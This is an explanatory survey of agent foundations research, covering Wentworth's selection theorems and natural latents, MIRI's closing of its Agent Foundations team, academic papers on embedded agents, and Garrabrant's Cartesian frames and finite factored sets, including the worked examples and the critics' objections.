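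### Learning from real agents

Wentworth differs more from Garrabrant in method. *Logical Induction* starts with properties that a good reasoner should have and looks for a definition that would imply them, while Wentworth starts with things that already behave like agents. In episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he told the host, Daniel Filan, that the way to get information about ideal agency is to "go look at real agents".

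One of Wentworth's examples is the bacterium E. coli, which tracks the sugar concentration around it. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this behavior in terms of information, decisions and goals, but their models are systems of chemical reactions that contain no explicit goals. Wentworth wants a method for identifying the goals and world-models in such a system, and hopes to apply it to neural networks.

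Another case is the financial market. The coherence theorems imply that if nobody can extract free money from a system through trades, the system must act as if it were maximizing expected utility. Wentworth looked for the utility function of a market and found an economic result showing that even an ideal market need not have one. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap one stock for the other depends on their earlier trades, since some sequences of trades leave more of the wealth with people who like Apple. The theorems assume that preferences don't depend on how the system reached its current state. Wentworth used markets as evidence that the theory of ideal agents was wrong, whereas Garrabrant and his co-authors had used an unexploitable market as the design for an ideal reasoner.

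The contrast between Wentworth and Garrabrant is easy to exaggerate. Wentworth told Filan that he too wants to understand ideal agents, as the limit that real ones approach. And "listing desiderata" describes *Logical Induction* better than it describes Garrabrant's work in general. In his comment under *Embedded Agents*, Garrabrant compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. He quoted Evan Hubinger's story about a puzzle Garrabrant had once given him, involving robots in a maze. In the story, Hubinger guessed at solutions and tried to break them, while Garrabrant's habit was to prove whatever he could about the system until he had proved a solution. Garrabrant thought the story didn't quite capture his approach.

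Wentworth is looking for results he calls "selection theorems". In *Selection Theorems*, he defines them as results that describe what kind of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process could be evolution, the training of a neural network or competition for profit. Modularity is one trait such a theorem might cover. Organisms are consistently modular and trained networks seem to be as well, but Wentworth told Filan that nobody yet has the right definition of modularity to put in a theorem.

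Later, forum writers surveying the field drew a similar distinction between normative and descriptive questions. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* makes modest use of Garrabrant and Demski's categories, taking their four embedded agency problems as its list of normative questions, which an ambitious agent or its creator would have to solve. Its descriptive questions are for people trying to understand a physical system as an agent, and *Some summaries of agent foundations work* places selection theorems on the descriptive side.

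### Natural latents

In his later work, Wentworth studies when different minds will arrive at the same abstractions, which he calls natural. Some evidence that natural abstractions exist is that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept before they hear the word. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which one agent's concepts translate into another's.

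Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, or latent, and the two latents may be quite different. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once the latent is known, the observations are independent of each other. The bias of a die does this for a series of rolls.
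- *Redundancy*: each observation is enough by itself to determine the latent. Any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle may reveal the bicycle's colour.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for chunks of the gas that are far apart. Every chunk has the same temperature, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about one chunk from the details of another.

The proof uses the requirement that Bob's latent also satisfy mediation, which means that any information X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through it. If Alice's latent is redundant, both observations contain it, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so each observation alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition. Only natural latents therefore come with the guarantee.

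The theorem also holds approximately, which matters because most interesting cases are approximate. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then does it again. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the two medians will almost certainly be the same. The median is then approximately redundant, and the coin's bias approximately determines it.

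These results answer one question from the 2019 post, how to translate between maps. They also bear on what Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis, in which an agent discovers that its goal relies on concepts missing from its new picture of the world. But the theorem applies only after Alice and Bob have reached the same predictions and agreed on how to divide up the observations. It doesn't explain how they learned to do so, which is the sort of question Demski thought a one-shot theory would leave out. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that describes itself, and many sets of observations have no natural latent. In 2019 Wentworth expected that, with abstraction solved, answers to embedded agency would "probably just drop out naturally", but this has not happened yet.

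### The end of MIRI's team

MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had originally set up and sponsored the team, had grown more doubtful as AI progressed that this type of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with separate funding, but decided against both. MIRI also praised the team's work in the newsletter.

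Garrabrant had similarly written in a comment under the 2018 series that agent foundations was more likely to help if timelines were long. Demski described the practical effects in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). In August he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no new funding. Dealing with the decision, then job and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time that year.

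In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee said, as a personal opinion, that many of the team's ideas had become "foundational to discussions of agency in the broader AI sphere". The employee is not a neutral judge, but three academic papers from 2025 offer some support for the claim.

### Embedded agents in academic research

The first of them, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), studies the most direct way to embed AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts what it will observe and treats its own actions as coming from outside. The paper's variant, joint AIXI, uses one universal predictor for actions and observations together, as if the same laws produced both. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

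Wyeth and Hutter prove that the predictor can fail in a very simple world, where the reward is 1 when the agent chooses 1 and 0 when it chooses 0. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident of this pattern. They also found a partial repair. The predictor's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictor learns any deterministic world, whatever the actions. The failure requires a sequence of actions that no program could generate. Joint AIXI might never act that way, so how well it would behave is still an open question.

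Their reference list does not include *Embedded Agency*, but they probably didn't arrive at the idea independently. They cite Orseau and Ring and 2015 papers by MIRI researchers, and they remark that people often compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, which is Alexei's situation. By 2025 the term was apparently familiar enough to use without a source.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, do cite Demski and Garrabrant for the shift to agents that model themselves as part of their environment. Hutter is again a co-author, and most of the team works at Google. The paper's agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. This matters when several learners predict one another, because each one's forecast depends on what the others forecast about it.

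Under standard game theory, two copies of one program playing the Prisoner's Dilemma should both defect, since defecting has the higher payoff whatever the other does. An agent that predicts itself and its twin together treats its own choice as evidence of the twin's choice, and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues define "embedded equilibria" to describe such behaviour. They prove that their agents approach one kind of embedded equilibrium if each agent's starting beliefs give some probability to the true universe, including the agent itself. Reflective oracles, the device from MIRI's 2015 work that Kusum also used, make it possible to meet this condition. The agents also favour simple universes, and a universe full of similar agents takes fewer bits to describe, so they expect some similarity from the start.

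This is a substantial use of the concept, and it makes progress on two of Emmy's difficulties, which are copies of herself and the absence of the true world from her list. It does not make the agent smaller than its world, because the theory still assumes unlimited computing power. In his 2019 exchange with Wentworth, Demski called reflective oracles "basically unrealistic" and preferred logical inductors, which are at least computable. Wyeth and Hutter view reflective oracles more favorably, because a computation can approach one in the limit, but they also consider the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

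Forum writers have also applied the concept to existing systems. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* uses it to examine why language-model systems lack robust guarantees of correctness and may be misaligned. Its author is unconvinced that strong assurances are possible for systems not designed for formal verification.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study continual learning in *The World Is Bigger!*. A common idea in that field is that the world is always bigger than the agent, so the agent should keep adapting and never settle on a fixed solution. Earlier researchers limited the agent by hand, for instance by restricting its memory. *The World Is Bigger!* instead defines the agent as a program running inside its environment. The paper's example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its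 own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns on the grid can carry out any computation, so they could in principle run an agent.

They prove that any such agent, however large it grows, is limited by the size of its internal state. They propose a goal called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that becomes more complex while remaining predictable from past experience. An agent that stops learning does worse by this measure. In their experiments, standard deep networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep networks without nonlinear steps sustained more of it as they grew.

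Lewandowski and colleagues cite Demski and Garrabrant for the point that researchers usually leave embeddedness out of the problem, and then base their own definition on it. Their agent still has designated inputs and outputs by definition, unlike Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent. Her lack of clear channels is one of the four ways she differs from Alexei, their non-embedded agent.

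## Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, from 2020

Emmy, the embedded agent in Demski and Garrabrant's series, has no clear boundary between herself and her world. In 2020 Garrabrant published a series of forum posts on *Cartesian frames*, which treat any such boundary as one of many ways to describe the same events. Someone watching a football match can think of a whole team as the agent, with the pitch and the other team as its environment, or of a single player as the agent, with his teammates as part of the environment too.

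### What an agent can make happen

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·). A is a set of options for the agent and E a set of options for the environment. The dot is an evaluation function, which takes one option from each and returns a world in W. With only a few options, a frame is just a table. In Garrabrant's simplest example, the agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is either rainy or sunny:

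| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

An agent can *ensure* a property of the world if at least one row contains only worlds with that property. It can *prevent* the property if at least one row contains no such worlds, and it *controls* the property if it can do both. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can't ensure that it has an umbrella exactly when it rains, because each row contains one world where that fails.

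If the agent can look out of the window first, the table gains two rows, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it's sunny". The agent now also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. Suppose the table also has a third column, in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born and every option leads to the same world. Then the agent controls nothing, because any property it can ensure must hold in the meteor world, so it can't also prevent that property.

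Garrabrant defines what an agent can learn in a similar way. A property is *observable* if, for any two options a and b, the agent also has an option that amounts to "a if the property holds, otherwise b". Rain is observable in the table with the window but not in the original one. It follows that agents can't observe anything they can influence. Suppose that, in some environment, option a makes a property true and option b makes it false. The option "b if the property holds, otherwise a" would make the property false if it were true and true if it were false, so no such option can exist.

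Mathematicians already knew Cartesian frames as Chu spaces. Garrabrant gave them a new name because he was interpreting them as agents, which raised different mathematical questions. He could still use the existing operations. Swapping the rows and columns swaps the roles of agent and environment. Another operation combines two agents into a team that can do anything they could do together, and a third forms an agent that can choose from either agent's options.

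*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers. Decision theorists usually take a list of acts as given and ask which is best, whereas this paper is about the acts themselves. In one example, a driver can take the seaside road, which she values at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, or the highway, which is always worth 5. Then she discovers a country road that is worth 6 in any weather. The paper relates her old table of acts and outcomes to her new one by a *morphism*, a pair of functions g from old acts to new acts and h from new environments to old ones. For every old act a and new environment f, doing a in h(f) must have the same outcome as doing g(a) in f. A morphism exists from the old table to the new one because the driver can still do everything she could before. None exists in the other direction, since no act in the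 old table has an outcome worth 6.

The authors hoped to use such comparisons to study groups. A corporation can count as one agent, its sales department as a subagent, and a personal assistant as a subagent of both. Philosophers could then hold a group to the same standard of rationality as its members, while recognizing that its options differ from theirs. A person who has made a commitment is also a subagent of her earlier self, with fewer options.

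Lopez-Wild later co-wrote *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, the 2026 paper that comes close to logical induction without citing it. At least one of its authors therefore probably knew of Garrabrant's work.

### Who used Cartesian frames

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised alignment research in a newsletter, welcomed the theory as the first good formalisation of where to draw the line around an agent. He also warned readers not to expect a result showing how to find agents inside a neural network. A frame assumes free choice, so it doesn't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. It also describes what an agent could do, but not what it will or should do.

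One early reader, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, showed how to translate frames into his own formalism, "generalised models". Machine-checked proofs of results from the series appeared under DeepMind's name. The reader who was formalising the results found that a set of all Cartesian frames can't exist if agents may be infinite sets of any size. Such a set would need a different frame for each of its subsets, and a set always has more subsets than members. Garrabrant replied that restricting the theory to finite frames would probably lose little, since he had mostly been imagining finite cases.

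*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) is a clearer case of use by someone outside Garrabrant's circle. It uses Cartesian frames to model a world with several optimizers, because they formally separate the agent from its environment while still allowing the agent to be part of the world. It also uses Garrabrant's definitions of what an agent can control and observe.

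### Factoring a set

Cartesian frames have no built-in notion of time, though they can imitate one. In a chess game, Alice's second move can depend on Bob's first, but her first move can't. Bob's first move is therefore not observable in the frame that covers all of Alice's choices. Reassigning Alice's first move to the environment gives a frame for Alice later in the game, in which Bob's first move is observable.

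Garrabrant's next formalism defines time directly. He introduced it in a talk, *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), where he said he found the subject about as exciting as logical induction. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives the formal version.

The theory starts with a finite set, which can stand for all the ways the world might be. A *partition* divides the set into non-overlapping parts and works like a variable, with one part for each value. A *factorization* is a collection of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each partition picks out exactly one element. A *finite factored set* is a finite set together with a factorization of it.

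Take the set {0, 1, 2, 3} and write its elements in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11. It has exactly four factorizations:

- {0}, {1}, {2}, {3} as a single factor, which is the trivial factorization;
- {0, 1}, {2, 3} with {0, 2}, {1, 3}, which are the first bit and the second bit;
- {0, 1}, {2, 3} with {0, 3}, {1, 2}, which are the first bit and whether the two bits differ;
- {0, 2}, {1, 3} with {0, 3}, {1, 2}, which are the second bit and whether the two bits differ.

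There can't be any others, because the numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to four. That leaves one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. In the second case, each part of one factor must share exactly one element with each part of the other, so all the parts are pairs. Four elements divide into two pairs in three ways, and any two of those ways make a factorization.

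A set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorization, but a set of six elements has 61 and a set of twelve has 13,638,241. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not list these numbers, and he added them in April 2021.

### History, orthogonality and time

The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If the factors are the first bit and the second bit, the history of "do the bits differ?" contains both. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories share no factors. One variable is *before* another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the two histories also differ.

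Conditional orthogonality applies once someone has learned a further fact. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, gives an example with two independent bits that turn out to be equal. Each bit still depends only on its own factor, but anyone who sees one now knows the other. The definition of a conditional history therefore also requires that, within the event that someone has learned, the factors in the history can still vary separately from all the others. When the bits are equal, neither factor meets this requirement alone, so the conditional history of each bit contains both factors, and the bits are not conditionally orthogonal.

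Garrabrant's main theorem connects these definitions to probability. Two variables are conditionally orthogonal given a third if and only if they are conditionally independent given the third in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. One direction is fairly intuitive, since variables that depend on separate independent factors should be independent. Conversely, if the histories overlap, at least one of these distributions makes the variables dependent. Garrabrant's proof relies on factoring polynomials.

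This theorem was modeled on Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, where an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Pearl's rule of *d-separation* determines which independences a graph implies. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. A variable in the middle of a chain, or a common cause, blocks a path when its value is known, while a common effect blocks a path unless its value, or the value of something it affects, is known. Researchers can also work backwards from independences in data to the graphs that could have produced them.

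Garrabrant matched the two theories term by term in slides for a talk:

| Pearl | Garrabrant |
|---|---|
| A given collection of variables | All partitions of a given set |
| Directed acyclic graph (arrows without loops) | Finite factored set |
| Directed path between variables | Time |
| No common ancestor | Orthogonality |
| d-separation | Conditional orthogonality |

Garrabrant's main complaint, in the first row, is that Pearl's method needs someone to supply the variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, will reason from the wrong variables. Garrabrant wanted to start with only a set of outcomes and their probabilities, and to treat every partition of the outcomes as a variable. Many of these variables completely determine one another, and Pearl's standard tools for inferring causes from observation don't handle that well.

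### Two bits and their exclusive-or

The difference shows up with just two binary variables, X and Y. Their *exclusive-or*, Z, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the data look like this:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 1% (Z = 0) | 9% (Z = 1) |
| **X = 1** | 81% (Z = 1) | 9% (Z = 0) |

X is 0 in 10% of all cases but in only about 1% of the cases where Y is 0, so X and Y are dependent. Someone who draws a causal graph of X and Y alone can't tell whether X affects Y, Y affects X, or something else affects both.

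But Z is 0 in 10% of cases whatever the value of X, so X and Z are independent. In a factored set that fits the data, their histories therefore have no factor in common. Any two of the three variables determine the third. Since Y and Z determine X, every factor in X's history must be in the history of Y or Z, and it can't be in Z's, so it is in Y's. By the same argument, Y's history also contains all of Z's, which isn't empty because Z varies. Y's history therefore contains all of X's and at least one other factor, so X is strictly before Y.

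Someone who added Z to a causal graph by hand could at least rule out that Y affects X, but would have no particular reason to add Z. Garrabrant's method includes Z automatically because Z is one of the partitions.

One sceptical reader wrote a short program that chose Y first, then chose X with probabilities that depended on Y, and produced the same table. So the data alone can't prove that X came first. Defenders of the method answer that the program needs exactly the right probabilities, and that the slightest change would make X and Z dependent. If X and Z are the independent inputs, they stay independent whatever their probabilities. The inference therefore assumes that independences in the data aren't coincidences. Pearl's method makes a similar assumption, known as faithfulness. Another reader doubted that this assumption was reasonable for a variable like Z, which someone constructed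 for the purpose. The doubt seems fair, because a method that considers every partition has many more chances to find a coincidence.

A commenter called cousin_it found a simple case where the method fails. If X and Y each have probability exactly one half, X is independent of Z however X and Y are related. For example, X could be "above median height" and Y "above median age". One could then conclude that height comes before age and, by symmetry, that age comes before height. Garrabrant replied that the theory assumes probabilities in general position, without such special values, and that he had ideas for handling symmetric cases separately. This is a real restriction, because medians and fair coins are common.

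### Time, causes and graphs

The same commenter questioned whether "before" means anything like time. Suppose Bob opens ten envelopes and then tells Alice what was in three of them. By Garrabrant's definition, Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's because it depends on fewer of the basic facts, even though she learned everything from him. Garrabrant accepted this result because he saw a variable as nothing more than the information it carries, which is partly why he spoke of time rather than causation. But when cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from such a "before", Garrabrant began his reply, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign."

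He was also less interested in statistics than the talk suggested, and mainly wanted to use factored sets for embedded agency. One of his proposals in the comments was a new definition of observation. An agent that raises its left or right hand without seeing a coin has two policies. An agent that sees the coin has four, since it can choose one hand for heads and one for tails. The second agent's choice splits into two parts, and the part about heads makes no difference when the coin lands tails. Garrabrant counts an agent as observing the coin if its choice is orthogonal to the coin and splits in this way.

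The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that readers would understand the theory faster as a change to Pearl's graphs. He described it as a two-layer graph in which everything observable is a function of independent noise variables, and the arrows may be deterministic. Garrabrant agreed that a long introduction for Pearl's followers might start there, but he would eventually discard all the graphs. Christiano then conceded that the two-layer graph was natural only for someone coming from Pearl. In a later review of the talk, Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, wrote that he kept going back to Pearl's diagrams and suspected that his dislike of combinatorics was partly why.

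Others tried to make the theory easier to follow, mostly without changing its mathematics. Rohin Shah's summary starts from deep learning, where a neural network finds useful features without anyone specifying them, and he warned that he had taken more liberties than usual in interpreting the results. Daniel Filan interviewed Garrabrant for AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) and also published a worked example of conditional orthogonality. Magdalena Wache explained the theory in pictures, with exercises, after a workshop led by John Wentworth.

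### Factored space models

In December 2024 Garrabrant, Matthias Mayer, Wache and others restated the theory for causality researchers under the name *factored space models*. They argue that causal graphs fail when some variables are deterministic functions of others. This is normal when a model includes both details and summaries of them.

Even taking a mean can cause the problem. Suppose a student has two independent exam marks, and a university decides whether to admit her based only on their mean and some luck. The four variables are the two marks, the mean and the decision. A good causal graph should imply only independences that hold (the Markov condition) and should imply all of them (faithfulness). If a graph meets both conditions, it can't have an arrow between two variables that become independent once some of the others are known.

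Anyone who knows both marks can work out the mean, so learning the mean gives them no more information about the decision. There can then be no arrow between the mean and the decision. Anyone who knows the mean learns nothing more about the decision from either mark, so there can be no arrow between a mark and the decision either. That leaves the decision unconnected to the other three variables, although it clearly depends on the mean. No causal graph of these four variables meets both conditions.

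A factored space with three factors, the two marks and luck, avoids this problem. Once the marks are known, the mean is fixed and its conditional history is empty. Once the mean is known, the decision depends only on luck, while each mark depends only on the factors for the marks. Both independences hold because the histories don't overlap.

The new name for conditional orthogonality is *structural independence*. The central theorem is again that structural independence holds exactly when ordinary independence holds in every distribution that makes the factors independent. This generalises the classical theorem that d-separation identifies exactly the independences a graph implies. Mayer explains that any causal graph can be converted into a factored space in which structural independence between the graph's variables matches d-separation, and inclusion between histories matches ancestry.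 Together these determine the whole graph. Garrabrant can therefore do without graphs and lose nothing they express, though they may still be easier to read.

Mayer's paper grew out of a master's thesis at the University of Bonn and is the most substantial extension so far. Garrabrant had proved his theorem only for finite sets, and once suspected it would fail for infinitely many factors. Mayer proves a version for any number of factors, finite or infinite, and for continuous variables. The main difficulty is that a continuous variable usually takes any exact value with probability zero, so the finite definition of a conditional history can't be applied one value at a time. Mayer replaces it with a random set of factors that can change with the outcome. He also restricts the theorem to distributions that give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under a chosen reference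 distribution. He ends by using the theory to find a causal direction in a toy example.

In the April 2025 version of his paper, Mayer lists the work on factored space models as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*. He is one of Garrabrant's co-authors on that work, so the main extension of finite factored sets comes from a collaborator. Cartesian frames have been developed less, but people working independently of Garrabrant have used them more, in Armstrong's translation and the 2024 paper on optimizers.
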